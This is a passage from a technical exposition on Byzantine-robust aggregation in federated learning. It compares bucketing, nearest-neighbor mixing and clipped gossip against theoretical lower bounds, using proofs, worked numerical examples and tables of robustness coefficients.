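Attackers can control the median in some rounds even if they hold less than half of the buckets on average. In the row with 100 clients and $s=5$, they hold about 42% of the buckets on average, but half of them in one round out of ten. The median of 20 numbers is the midpoint between the tenth and the eleventh. If attackers hold half of the buckets and all send huge positive values, the eleventh number comes from one of their buckets, so they can move the median as far as they want. Choosing $s=4$ removes this risk completely and gives up little variance reduction, since the variance falls to a quarter of its original value instead of a fifth.

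The rows with 20 clients correspond to an experiment in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, which trained a model on handwritten digits while the attackers sent a large negative multiple of the honest average. Rules combined with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, whereas the same rules without it withstood at least six. This agrees with the count for pairs, in which four attackers can never spoil half of the ten buckets, but five do so in about half of all rounds.

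Karimireddy and colleagues report that grouping in pairs still worked with 53 clients and close to 25% attackers. This is consistent with the limit, since the attackers' share was just below it. Their attack was also much milder. The attackers sent the honest average reversed and shrunk to a tenth of its length, and the paper on truncated-quadratic loss notes that even the plain average can withstand this.

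### Why the trimmed mean turns into the median

Bucketing also leaves the trimmed mean with fewer values to average. To be safe, the rule must still drop $f$ values from each end of every coordinate after bucketing reduces the number of inputs from $n$ to $m$. It then averages $m-2f$ values instead of $n-2f$. At the largest safe bucket size, $m$ is only just above $2f$, so very few values remain.

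Allouah and colleagues encountered this with 17 clients and four attackers. Buckets of two give nine averages, and the trimmed mean cuts four from each end, which leaves only the median. The trimmed mean and the median therefore produced identical results. The same happens with two attackers, because the formula gives $s=4$, which makes five buckets, and the trimmed mean cuts two from each end. Without bucketing, it would have averaged 13 of the 17 updates. Bucketing doesn't always reduce the trimmed mean to the median. With 25 clients, five attackers and buckets of two, three of the 13 values remain after trimming.

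The trimmed mean owes its better $\kappa$ to averaging many values. To see how much of this advantage bucketing removes, take the proved values of $\kappa$ for $m$ inputs and divide them by $s$, because the honest variance they multiply is about $s$ times smaller on average. This leaves out a small extra error, which arises because the attacker-free buckets do not include every honest client. For 100 clients and ten attackers, the results are:

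| $s$ | Buckets | Values the trimmed mean keeps | $\kappa/s$, trimmed mean | $\kappa/s$, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | none | none |

Buckets of two improve the bound for the median, but every bucket size worsens the bound for the trimmed mean. The two bounds are equal at $s=4$, and at $s=5$ the trimmed mean has nothing left to average. These are upper bounds, so bucketing may do better in practice, but they give no theoretical reason to bucket before a trimmed mean.

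### Two objections to random groups

Allouah and colleagues make two objections to bucketing. The first is that, in the worst case, it raises the attackers' share by a factor of $s$, as counted above. The second concerns the variance and applies even when there are no attackers.

For any order of the clients, the updates can be identical within each bucket but differ between buckets. Each bucket's average then equals the updates that went into it, so the averages have the same variance as the original updates. Such inputs exist for every bucket size $s$ that leaves more than one bucket, so no such $s$ guarantees that the variance will fall in any particular round.

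A complete failure to reduce the variance is mainly a danger when there are few clients. In the earlier example with two clients at +1 and two at −1, pairing did not reduce the variance at all in one shuffle out of three. With eight clients split evenly between +1 and −1, this happens in about one shuffle out of 12, and with 20 clients in about one out of 730. Partial failures are more common.

Allouah and colleagues also looked for this instability in training. They used 17 clients, two of them attackers, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images. At each step they measured how far the server's vector was from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates. This error was less stable and consistently larger with bucketing than with nearest-neighbor mixing. The setup was hard for bucketing because the formula gives buckets of four, so there are only five inputs.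 The two attackers land in different buckets in 82% of rounds, so 12% of the clients control 40% of the inputs in those rounds.

### When reshuffling is an answer

The server draws a new order in every round, which answers both objections. The convergence theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues bounds the average squared length of the gradient over the whole run, and this requires only a bound on the expected error of each aggregation. The model moves only a small step in each round, so a few poor steps among many good ones do limited harm.

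This is a sufficient answer if the bucket size is below $n/(2f)$ and the aim is good average progress over a long run. With buckets that small, even the worst shuffle leaves the attackers with less than half of the buckets, so the error in every round stays bounded. If the attackers can get half of the buckets, reshuffling doesn't protect the model, because a single such round can move it arbitrarily far. With 100 clients, ten attackers and $s=5$, a run of 800 rounds would contain about 83 rounds in which the attackers have half of the buckets.

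The reply does not provide a guarantee for each round either. Allouah and colleagues note that the shuffle is still random even if clients eliminate sampling noise by computing their gradients on all their data. The guarantee for bucketing depends on the attackers not knowing the order in advance. If they could predict it, they could save their strongest attacks for the worst shuffles.

Suppose four honest clients send +1, four send −1, and two attackers send huge positive values. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. Without bucketing, the fifth and sixth of the ten sorted values are both +1, so the median is +1 and its squared error is 1 in every round.

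With $s=2$ there are five buckets, and the attackers can spoil at most two, which is within the limit. With probability 8/9 they land in different buckets. Their two averages are then the largest, and the median is the highest of the three honest pairs. This is +1 if at least one of those pairs consists of two +1s, and 0 otherwise. The chance of such a pair depends on which honest clients the attackers have taken as partners:

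- two +1s, with probability 3/14, after which the chance is 1/5;
- two −1s, with probability 3/14, after which a pair of +1s is certain;
- one of each, with probability 8/14, after which the chance is 3/5.

Together these give 3/5. With probability 1/9 the attackers share a bucket, and the median is the second highest of four honest pairs. It is +1 only if the +1s have all paired up among themselves, which happens in 9 of the 105 possible pairings, or 3/35. The expected squared error is therefore

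$$\frac89\cdot\frac35+\frac19\cdot\frac{3}{35}=\frac{19}{35}\approx 0.54 .$$

Bucketing cuts the expected squared error almost in half. But the error in any single round is either 0 or 1, and in more than half of the rounds it is as large as without bucketing. So no bound on $\kappa$ below 1 can hold for this procedure.

The errors also all have the same sign, because the median is never below 0. Its average over many rounds is therefore 19/35 as well, and the model keeps drifting in the attackers' direction at a little over half the speed. Without the attackers, the median of the four pair averages would be 0 in every shuffle. Reshuffling averages out the random differences between shuffles, but it does not remove a bias that the attackers introduce in every round.

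## How does nearest-neighbor mixing work, and what does it do to the attackers' influence?

Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues proposed after their criticism of bucketing, also averages updates before the robust rule runs, but it groups them by distance and not at random. In each round the server does the following:

1. For every update $x_i$, it measures the distance to all $n$ updates, including $x_i$ itself at distance 0.
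2. It picks the $n-f$ closest ones. These form the set $N_i$, the same neighborhood that Krum uses for its scores.
3. It replaces $x_i$ with the average of that neighborhood,
$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j .$$
4. It runs its usual robust rule on $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

Each neighborhood has $n-f$ members because there are $n-f$ honest clients. A larger neighborhood would include at least one attacker's vector, however far away it was, and a smaller one would average fewer honest updates. Step 1 compares every pair of updates, so the computation grows with $n^2$.

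With $f=0$, every neighborhood contains all the clients, so every $y_i$ is the plain average. In the earlier example of five clients at +1 and four at −1, the median and Krum then return the exact mean, 1/9. Mixing is also exact with attackers present if every attacker's vector is farther from each honest client than the honest clients are from one another. Each honest client's neighborhood then consists of the $n-f$ honest clients, and its average is the honest mean. The honest variance after mixing is therefore zero, so any rule with a finite $\kappa$ must return that mean.

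### A fixed share, but a shifted mean

Mixing turns $n$ input vectors into $n$ output vectors, and attackers choose the pivots for only $f$ of the outputs. With 25 clients, five of them attackers, the attackers' share of the robust rule's inputs stays at 20%, whereas buckets of two can raise it to 38%.

In exchange, mixing lets a single attacker's vector enter the neighborhoods of many honest clients at once, whereas under bucketing each attacker affects one bucket. The vector has to be close to those clients' vectors to be included. In each neighborhood it enters, it has a weight of $1/(n-f)$ and takes a place that an honest update would otherwise have had. The honest clients' averages remain close to the honest mean, but the attackers can push many of them in the same direction, which biases the honest inputs.

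The earlier ten-client example, with four honest clients at +1, four at −1 and two attackers, shows how large this bias can be when the robust rule is the median. The honest mean is 0, and each neighborhood has eight members.

If the attackers send huge values, no honest neighborhood includes them. All eight honest averages are 0, and so is the median.

If the attackers copy +1, six clients are at +1. Each averages six +1s and two −1s, which gives 0.5. Each client at −1 averages four +1s and four −1s, which gives 0. Six of the ten averages are 0.5, so the median is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25.

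The attackers do best by sending 2.9. For an honest client at +1, this is 1.9 away, slightly nearer than the clients at −1, which are 2 away. Both attackers therefore get in, and two of the −1s drop out:

$$\frac{4\cdot 1+2\cdot 2.9+2\cdot(-1)}{8}=0.975 .$$

The attackers' own averages are also 0.975. A client at −1 still has an average of 0, because the attackers are 3.9 away from it. The median is 0.975, with a squared error of about 0.95.

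The table compares these squared errors with those of the median alone and with the expected ones for buckets of two.

| Both attackers send | Median alone | Buckets of two, on average | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a huge value | 1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Mixing eliminates the error from the crude attack but barely reduces it for the careful one. With the attackers at 2.9, the average of the honest clients' outputs is 0.4875, so half of the final error of 0.975 is bias. The other half arises because the median again falls in one of two groups, which are now at 0 and 0.975. The careful attack also requires precision. If the attackers move from 2.9 to 3.1, they are no longer among the neighbors of the honest clients at +1, and the error falls to 0. However, the usual threat model assumes that attackers know the honest updates, which lets them stay just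 within the distance at which they still count as neighbors.

The careful attack is much weaker when attackers are rare. Suppose there are 21 clients, with ten honest ones at +1, ten at −1 and one attacker at 2.9. A client at +1 then averages ten +1s, nine −1s and the 2.9, which gives $3.9/20=0.195$. The median after mixing is also 0.195, so the squared error is about 0.04, compared with 1 for the median without mixing. In general, attackers slightly closer to +1 than the clients at −1 are shift the clients at +1 by almost $4f/(n-f)$, which is 1 in the ten-client example and 0.2 in this one.

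### Step 1: any neighborhood average is close to the honest mean

Allouah and colleagues' proof starts with an arbitrary point $\mu$, called the pivot. Let $N_\mu$ be the set of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, $y_\mu$ their average, and $S$ the set of honest clients. Both $N_\mu$ and $S$ have $n-f$ members. At most $f$ members of $N_\mu$ are attackers, and for each one that gets in, one honest client stays out. In the difference between the two averages, the clients that belong to both sets cancel:

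$$y_\mu-\bar x_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\left[\sum_{i\in N_\mu\setminus S}(x_i-\mu)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus N_\mu}(x_i-\mu)\right].$$

Subtracting $\mu$ from every term changes nothing, because the two sums have equally many terms. Together they have at most $2f$. The squared length of a sum of $k$ vectors is at most $k$ times the sum of their squared lengths, so

$$\|y_\mu-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{2f}{(n-f)^2}\left[\sum_{i\in N_\mu\setminus S}\|x_i-\mu\|^2+\sum_{i\in S\setminus N_\mu}\|x_i-\mu\|^2\right].$$

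The sum over the attackers is the dangerous one, since they can send anything. But every attacker's vector in the neighborhood is at least as close to the pivot as every honest update left out of it. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) states this as a "pairing property": match each admitted attacker with an excluded honest client, and the attacker is never the farther of the two. The attackers' sum is therefore no larger than the sum over the excluded honest clients, which in turn is no larger than the sum over all honest clients. This gives

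$$\|y_\mu-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\mu\|^2 .$$

The attackers' vectors no longer appear on the right-hand side. Only the spread of the honest updates around the pivot matters.

### Step 2: mixing shrinks variance and bias together

Now take each honest update $x_i$ as the pivot in turn and average the inequality over all of them. On the right this produces the mean squared distance between two honest updates, which is twice the honest variance. On the left is the mean squared distance of the mixed honest updates from the original honest mean. That quantity splits into the variance of the mixed updates around their own average $\bar y_S$ and the squared bias of this average:

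$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar y_S\|^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\|\bar y_S-\bar x_S\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

The bound has to cover bias as well as variance, because if the attackers could move all the honest averages to the same wrong place, the variance would be zero and the robust rule would return the wrong answer. In the ten-client example with attackers at 2.9, the variance and the squared bias are each about 0.24. Their sum is 0.48, well below the bound of 2.

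### Step 3: the robust rule inherits the reduction

Let $z$ be the output of an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule on the mixed updates. Its squared distance from $\bar y_S$ is at most $\kappa$ times their variance. To get from $\bar y_S$ to the original mean $\bar x_S$, the proof uses Young's inequality, $(a+b)^2\le(1+\frac1\kappa)a^2+(1+\kappa)b^2$, with $a$ as the rule's own error and $b$ as the bias:

$$\|z-\bar x_S\|^2\le\left(1+\tfrac1\kappa\right)\kappa\cdot\text{variance}+(1+\kappa)\cdot\text{squared bias}=(1+\kappa)\left(\text{variance}+\text{squared bias}\right).$$

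Both terms end up with the same factor, so Step 2 applies directly. Mixing followed by the rule is $(f,\kappa')$-robust with

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For a rule such as the geometric median, $\kappa$ levels off at a nonzero constant as the fraction of attackers $f/n$ goes to zero, but with mixing $\kappa'$ also goes to zero.

The proof takes no expectation, so the bound holds in every round, unlike the lemma for bucketing. The same updates always produce the same neighborhoods, apart from ties, and the proof works however the server breaks them. The bound also holds whatever the attackers know, because the method doesn't rely on a secret order. The proof doesn't use the fact that the members of $S$ are honest, so it applies to every set of $n-f$ clients, as the definition of $\kappa$ requires.

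### Why the distances are squared

The definition of $\kappa$ uses squared distances. The paper on $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness studies a method that takes fixed-length steps in the direction of the aggregated vector, and its analysis requires a bound on plain distances instead. For mixing, the paper proves such a bound with coefficient $(8\kappa+4)\,\alpha C$, where $\alpha\le f/(n-f)$ and $\kappa$ is now the base rule's coefficient for plain distances. The proof assumes that no honest update's distance from the honest mean exceeds $C$ times the average such distance. This always holds with $C=n-f$, but then $\alpha C$ can be as large as $f$ and the benefit of mixing disappears.

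Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose 99 honest clients send 0, one honest client sends 1, and a single attacker sends 0. Any rule with a finite coefficient must return 0, because the 100 clients at 0 might be the honest ones. The true honest mean is 0.01 and the average distance from it is 0.0198, so the error is about half the average distance. Adding more honest clients at 0 keeps this ratio near one half. The squared error is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, a ratio of about 1%. Squaring gives the lone outlier much more weight in the measure of spread, so the error from losing it is small by comparison.

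### An input that mixing makes worse

Mixing lowers the worst-case error when attackers are rare, but it can raise the error on some inputs. In another example with 21 clients, 19 honest clients send 0, one honest client sends 1, and the attacker sends −0.99. The honest clients' values have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0475.

The median alone returns 0, with a squared error of 0.0025. With mixing, each client at 0 includes the attacker in its average and leaves out the honest client at 1, because the attacker is slightly closer (0.99 versus 1). Its average is therefore $-0.99/20=-0.0495$. The attacker's own average is the same, so the median is $-0.0495$ and the squared error is 0.0099, about four times as large. The attacker has replaced a positive honest vector with its own negative one, and both the removal and the addition lower the average.

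The squared error is 0.21 times the honest variance. This ratio is about five times the one in the ±1 example with 21 clients, so an even split is not the worst case for mixing. If $f$ honest clients hold the outlying value and $f$ attackers mirror it, the ratio approaches $4f/(n-2f)$. The sum of variance and squared bias is then nearly $4f/(n-f)$ times the original variance, half the bound in Step 2, so the constant 8 in that step is at most twice as large as necessary. The gap is larger in Step 3. For the median with these 21 clients, the theorem gives $\kappa'\le 2.2$, while this attack shows only that the true value is at least about 0.21.

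### When the bound improves on the rule alone

The factor $8f/(n-f)$ is below 1 only when attackers make up less than a ninth of the clients. Above that share, the theorem does not guarantee that mixing reduces anything. Even below it, the factor has to outweigh the step from $\kappa$ to $\kappa+1$. As *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* points out, the bound beats the base rule's own coefficient only if

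$$\frac fn<\frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa} .$$

For 100 clients, the proved coefficients without and with mixing are:

| Rule | $f=1$, alone | $f=1$, mixed | $f=5$, alone | $f=5$, mixed | $f=10$, alone | $f=10$, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either median | 4.1 | 0.41 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 0.57 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.6 |

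Mixing improves the guarantee for Krum and the medians about tenfold when there is one attacker, but gives no advantage when there are ten. It worsens the bound for the trimmed mean at every number of attackers, because that rule's coefficient already shrinks with $f/n$ and the theorem only adds a larger constant. Allouah and colleagues nevertheless found that mixing helped the trimmed mean considerably in training. They suspect that an average-case analysis could explain this improvement, which their worst-case analysis does not.

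The table assumes that the server knows $f$. If it allows for $\hat f$ attackers and there are only $f\le\hat f$, it averages $n-\hat f$ neighbors, fewer than it could. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to this case, with

$$\kappa'\le\frac{12\hat f(\kappa+1)}{n-f} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the base rule's coefficient for $f$ attackers. The numerator depends on the attackers the server fears, not on those who exist. The nine honest clients from the first example, with mean 0.11, show the effect. With $\hat f=0$, mixing and the median return the exact mean. With $\hat f=1$ they return 0.25, with $\hat f=2$ about 0.43, and with $\hat f=4$ they return +1, the same as the median alone.

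### The decentralized version: each node trusts itself

Nearest-neighbor mixing comes from training without a server. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies a network in which every node keeps its own copy of the model. In each round, a node takes a training step on its own data, sends the resulting model to the others and combines what it receives. In the combining step, called nearest-neighbor averaging, the node discards the $f$ received models farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own.

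Messages may arrive late, and a faulty node may never send one, so a node cannot wait for every other node. It waits for $n-f-1$ models, adds its own to make $n-f$, discards $f$ of them, and averages the remaining $n-2f$. With 26 nodes, five of them faulty, it averages 16 models.

An honest node has one vector that it can trust completely, its own, and it uses this vector as the pivot. Farhadkhani and colleagues describe this as the key to their proof. They measure the result with two numbers. The spread of the honest models must shrink by a factor $\alpha<1$, or the copies would drift apart, and the squared shift of their average must be at most $\lambda$ times the original spread. For $n\ge 11f$ they prove

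$$\alpha=\frac{9.88f}{n-f},\qquad \lambda=\frac{9f}{n-f} .$$

Several rounds of exchange per training step extend the tolerance to any $f<n/5$, but the nodes must then compute more gradients. In practice, one exchange tolerated more faulty nodes than the theorem guarantees. On CIFAR-10, with three faulty nodes among 16, it nearly matched the accuracy of fault-free training under all four attacks tested.

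Allouah and colleagues explain that a server cannot use the decentralized method directly because it has no data, and so no vector of its own to trust. They instead use every client's update as a pivot. Most of the resulting averages have honest pivots and are as good as those that honest nodes would compute for themselves. The rest have pivots that attackers chose, and the robust rule applied next must tolerate them. The honest averages need not agree exactly, because the server needs only one vector at the end.

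### A server that simulates gossip

Nearest-neighbor averaging is a special case of a broader method. In gossip algorithms, the nodes of a network repeatedly move their values toward those of their neighbors. Node $i$ adds up the differences $x_i-x_j$ and subtracts a multiple of the sum from its own value $x_i$. One attacker can ruin a plain sum, just as it can a plain average, so *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) replaces it with a robust sum.

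In 2026, in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, the same three researchers brought this back to the server. The server pretends that its clients form a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else, and it simulates one round of robust gossip on their updates:

$$y_i=x_i-F(x_i-x_1,\dots,x_i-x_n).$$

It then passes the $y_i$ to its usual robust rule. In this setting, a robust sum $F$ with constant $\rho$ is one that satisfies, for all vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

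$$\left\|F(z_1,\dots,z_n)-\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}z_j\right\|^2\le\rho\,\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|z_j\|^2 .$$

Mixing is the case where $F$ drops the $f$ longest differences and averages the remaining $n-f$. Subtracting this average from $x_i$ gives the average of the $n-f$ nearest updates, which is how mixing defines $y_i$. The inequality in Step 1 is the condition above with $\rho=4$.

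The general result takes only two lines. Put $z_j=x_i-x_j$, with $S$ as the honest clients. The average of these differences over $S$ is $x_i-\bar x_S$, so the left-hand side is exactly $\|y_i-\bar x_S\|^2$. Averaging over the honest $i$ turns the right-hand side into $\rho f/(n-f)$ times twice the honest variance. The contraction factor, which takes the place of $8f/(n-f)$ in Steps 2 and 3, is therefore

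$$\frac{2\rho f}{n-f},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa'\le\frac{2\rho f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

Setting $\rho=4$ gives the earlier bound, and a smaller $\rho$ gives a better one. Gaucher and colleagues had already found a practical rule with $\rho=2$, which shortens long differences instead of dropping them. For each pivot, the server shortens every difference longer than the $2f$-th longest to that difference's length, keeping its direction. The factor is then $4f/(n-f)$, half that of nearest-neighbor mixing. It stays below 1 as long as attackers make up less than a fifth of the clients, whereas nearest-neighbor mixing requires less than a ninth.

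Clipping gains the factor of two because it reduces the honest clients' share of the error by at least as much as the attackers can add. Each of the $f$ attackers can contribute at most the threshold length. When the server clips an honest difference, that difference contributes only its length minus the threshold to the error. At least $f$ honest differences are as long as the threshold or longer, so these subtractions cover everything the attackers can add. This leaves a sum over at most $2f$ honest differences, whereas dropping vectors leaves a sum over the excluded honest clients plus an equally large one over the admitted attackers.

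In the table for 100 clients, clipping halves every coefficient for mixing. With ten attackers, mixing and clipping reduce the coefficient for the medians to 2.7, compared with 5.1 for the medians alone. Even the trimmed mean improves slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82.

On the ten clients from the ±1 example, clipping followed by the median has a squared error of 0.25 if the attackers send huge values, 0 if they copy +1, and about 0.23 if they send 2.9. It does worse than nearest-neighbor mixing against huge values, because a distant attacker always has some influence on the result. But attackers gain nothing by sending values just inside a cutoff, and the largest of the three errors is 0.25, compared with 0.95 for nearest-neighbor mixing.

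Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no robust sum can have $\rho$ below 1. They construct a clipping rule that achieves $\rho = 1$, which would reduce the contraction factor to $2f/(n-f)$, but its threshold depends on knowing which clients are honest. It is an open question whether a rule can do as well without that knowledge.

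## How close do the guarantees come to the lower bounds?

Clipping halves the proved coefficient for mixing, and better rules or proofs might lower it further. Two lower bounds, one for aggregation rules and one for training as a whole, limit how far it can fall.

### Two limits that no method can beat

The lower bound on $\kappa$ takes only a little arithmetic. Allouah and colleagues let $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. If the clients at 0 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero, and a rule with a finite $\kappa$ must return exactly 0. But the clients at 1 may be honest too, with $f$ of the clients at 0 as the attackers. The honest mean is then $f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The rule cannot tell the two cases apart, so it still returns 0, and

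$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2}{\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}}=\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With 100 clients and five attackers this is 5/90, or about 0.056.

The lower bound for training uses the same trick with loss functions in place of numbers. Let $n-f$ clients have the loss $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ and $f$ clients the loss $\frac12\|\theta-z\|^2$, for some fixed vector $z$. If the first $n-f$ are the honest ones, their average gradient is $\theta$. If the $f$ clients that prefer $z$ are honest and $f$ of the others are attackers, the average honest gradient is $\theta-\frac{f}{n-f}z$. The server receives the same information in both cases and returns the same model. At that model the two gradients differ by $\frac{f}{n-f}z$, so at least one of them is at least half as long as this vector. Choosing the length of $z$ so that the heterogeneity is exactly $G^2$ gives

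$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$$

in at least one of the two cases, where $\hat\theta$ is the model that the server returns.

More rounds do not help, because the argument applies even to a server that has every client's full loss function. Choosing the model at random does not help either, because the squared lengths of the two gradients average at least the right-hand side for every model.

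Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of the same order, $\frac14\delta G^2$, by comparing a group without attackers to one in which a fraction $\delta$ of the clients pretend to have unusual data. A server that must allow for both cases will have an error in at least one of them. Protection against attackers can therefore reduce accuracy even when no attackers are present.

### How κ enters training

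Suppose that the honest clients' average loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance between two models, and that the server uses the learning rate $1/M$. One round then changes the loss by

$$L_H(\theta_t)-L_H(\theta_{t-1})\le\frac{1}{2M}\left(\|R_t-\nabla L_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2-\|\nabla L_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2\right).$$

The loss falls whenever the aggregation error is shorter than the gradient. With full gradients, the squared error is at most $\kappa G^2$, so training makes progress until the squared gradient is down to about that size. Adding up all $T$ rounds gives

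$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla L_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\frac{2M\,(L_H(\theta_0)-L^*)}{T},$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss.

This bounds the average over all rounds, but the server has to return one model and cannot observe the honest gradient. Allouah and colleagues have it return the model at which the aggregated vector $R_t$ was shortest, and they bound the squared gradient there by $4\kappa G^2$ plus a vanishing term of $4M(L_H(\theta_0)-L^*)/T$. The last step of their proof mistakenly uses the length of $R_t$ in place of the length of the honest gradient, and the two can differ by $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Correcting this raises the constant from 4 to 9 in a long run, but the error is still proportional to $\kappa G^2$. A server can avoid the larger constant by returning the model from a randomly chosen round, because the expected squared gradient is then the average above,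 which is at most $\kappa G^2$ plus the vanishing term.

If the coefficient $\kappa$ had its smallest possible value, $f/(n-2f)$, that average would be within a factor of four of the lower bound for training. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from $\kappa$, which preprocessing can reduce.

### On average or in every run

Bucketing and mixing both reduce the error of a median to the order of the lower bound, $(f/n)\,G^2$, but bucketing does so only on average over the shuffles.

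This difference matters little over a long run. With 100 clients, five attackers and buckets of four, followed by the median, the attackers can spoil at most five of the 25 buckets. The squared error therefore cannot exceed about $9.6\,G^2$ in any shuffle, and its expected value is at most about $1.8\,G^2$. The guarantee for mixing in this setting is $2.3\,G^2$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the chance that the average of many bounded random quantities exceeds its expected value by a given amount. Over 2,000 rounds, the chance that bucketing's average squared error exceeds $2.3\,G^2$ is less than one in 10,000 by this bound.

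That calculation assumes full gradients, a safe bucket size and attackers who cannot predict the shuffles. A guarantee that holds in every round matters more if the server aggregates only once or a few times, or if the final model depends mainly on the last few rounds.

### How loose are the constants?

"Optimal" in this literature means optimal up to a constant factor, and the factors are large. For 100 clients and five attackers, the proved coefficients compare with the lower bound as follows:

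| Method | Proved $\kappa$ | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.056 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 6 |
| Either median | 4.5 | 80 |
| Either median, buckets of four (on average) | 1.8 | 32 |
| Either median, mixing | 2.3 | 41 |
| Either median, mixing with clipping | 1.1 | 21 |
| Krum, mixing | 3.1 | 56 |

The bucketing entry is again the estimate $\kappa/s$, here for 25 inputs.

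As attackers become rarer, the multiple for a median alone grows without limit, because its coefficient levels off at 4 while the lower bound goes to zero. With mixing, the multiple levels off at about 40. That is the sense in which mixing is optimal and the median alone is not. At the other extreme, as attackers approach half of the clients, the bound for mixing with a median grows faster than the lower bound. For Krum it does not. Inserting Krum's coefficient into the theorem for mixing gives

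$$\kappa'\le\frac{48f}{n-2f}+\frac{8f}{n-f}\le\frac{56f}{n-2f},$$

so mixing followed by Krum stays within a factor of 56 of the lower bound for every $f<n/2$.

Mixing followed by the median is not necessarily 41 times worse than the best possible rule, because the factor of 41 compares its proven guarantee with the lower bound. The attack in which $f$ attackers mirror $f$ honest outliers forces a coefficient of nearly $4f/(n-2f)$, four times the lower bound. With five attackers among 100 clients, the true coefficient is therefore between about 0.22 and 2.3. Better proofs could reduce the upper end of this range, but they could not bring the coefficient down to the lower bound of $f/(n-2f)$.

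Mixing improves the guarantee of the geometric median only up to about 9.4% attackers, and that of Krum only up to about 9.8%. With clipping, the threshold for a median is about 17.8%. The trimmed mean alone has a better guarantee than any of the preprocessed rules in the table.

### Heterogeneity that grows with the gradient

All of these results assume that a single number $G^2$ bounds the disagreement among honest clients at every model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that even ordinary least-squares regression can violate this assumption. In its example, two honest clients fit a one-parameter model $\theta x$ to one data point each. One client has input 1 and target 0, and the other has input 0 and target 1. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, so the honest variance is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero.

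They therefore use a weaker assumption, which lets the disagreement grow with the gradient of the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

In the regression example, the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so the inequality holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$. $G$ describes the disagreement that remains at the joint optimum, and $B$ describes how fast that disagreement grows away from the optimum.

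A positive $B$ lowers the breakdown point, the corrupted fraction from which no error bound is possible. It is one half for $B=0$ and in general

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

For $B^2=1$ this is one third, which a limiting case of their proof illustrates. Divide the clients into three equal groups with the losses $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$, $\frac12\|\theta-z\|^2$ and a constant. Clients with a constant loss always have gradient 0. One of the other two groups consists of attackers, but the server cannot tell which. In either case, half of the honest clients always have gradient 0 and the other half all have the same optimum, as in the regression example, so $G=0$ and $B=1$. The honest optimum is 0 or $z$, and any model that the server returns is at least $\|z\|/2$ away from one of them. Since $\|z\|$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the server's error.

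The same construction works for other values of $B$. If $f$ of the $n-f$ honest clients have the same nonzero gradient and the rest have zero gradient, the honest variance is $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared norm of the average gradient. The assumption allows this when $B^2\ge(n-2f)/f$, or equivalently $f/n\ge1/(2+B^2)$.

Below the breakdown point, the lower bound on the squared gradient becomes

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

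The breakdown point can be very low if the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the assumption always holds with $B^2=2M_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $M_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client's loss and $\mu$ measures how strongly the average loss curves upward. A ratio $M_{\max}/\mu$ of 100 gives $B^2=199$ and a breakdown point of 0.5%. But this formula gives an upper estimate of $B^2$. In the regression example it gives 3, while the true value is 1.

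### How many attackers the proofs allow

With growing heterogeneity, the squared aggregation error is at most $\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla L_H\|^2$. Inserting this into the inequality for one round gives

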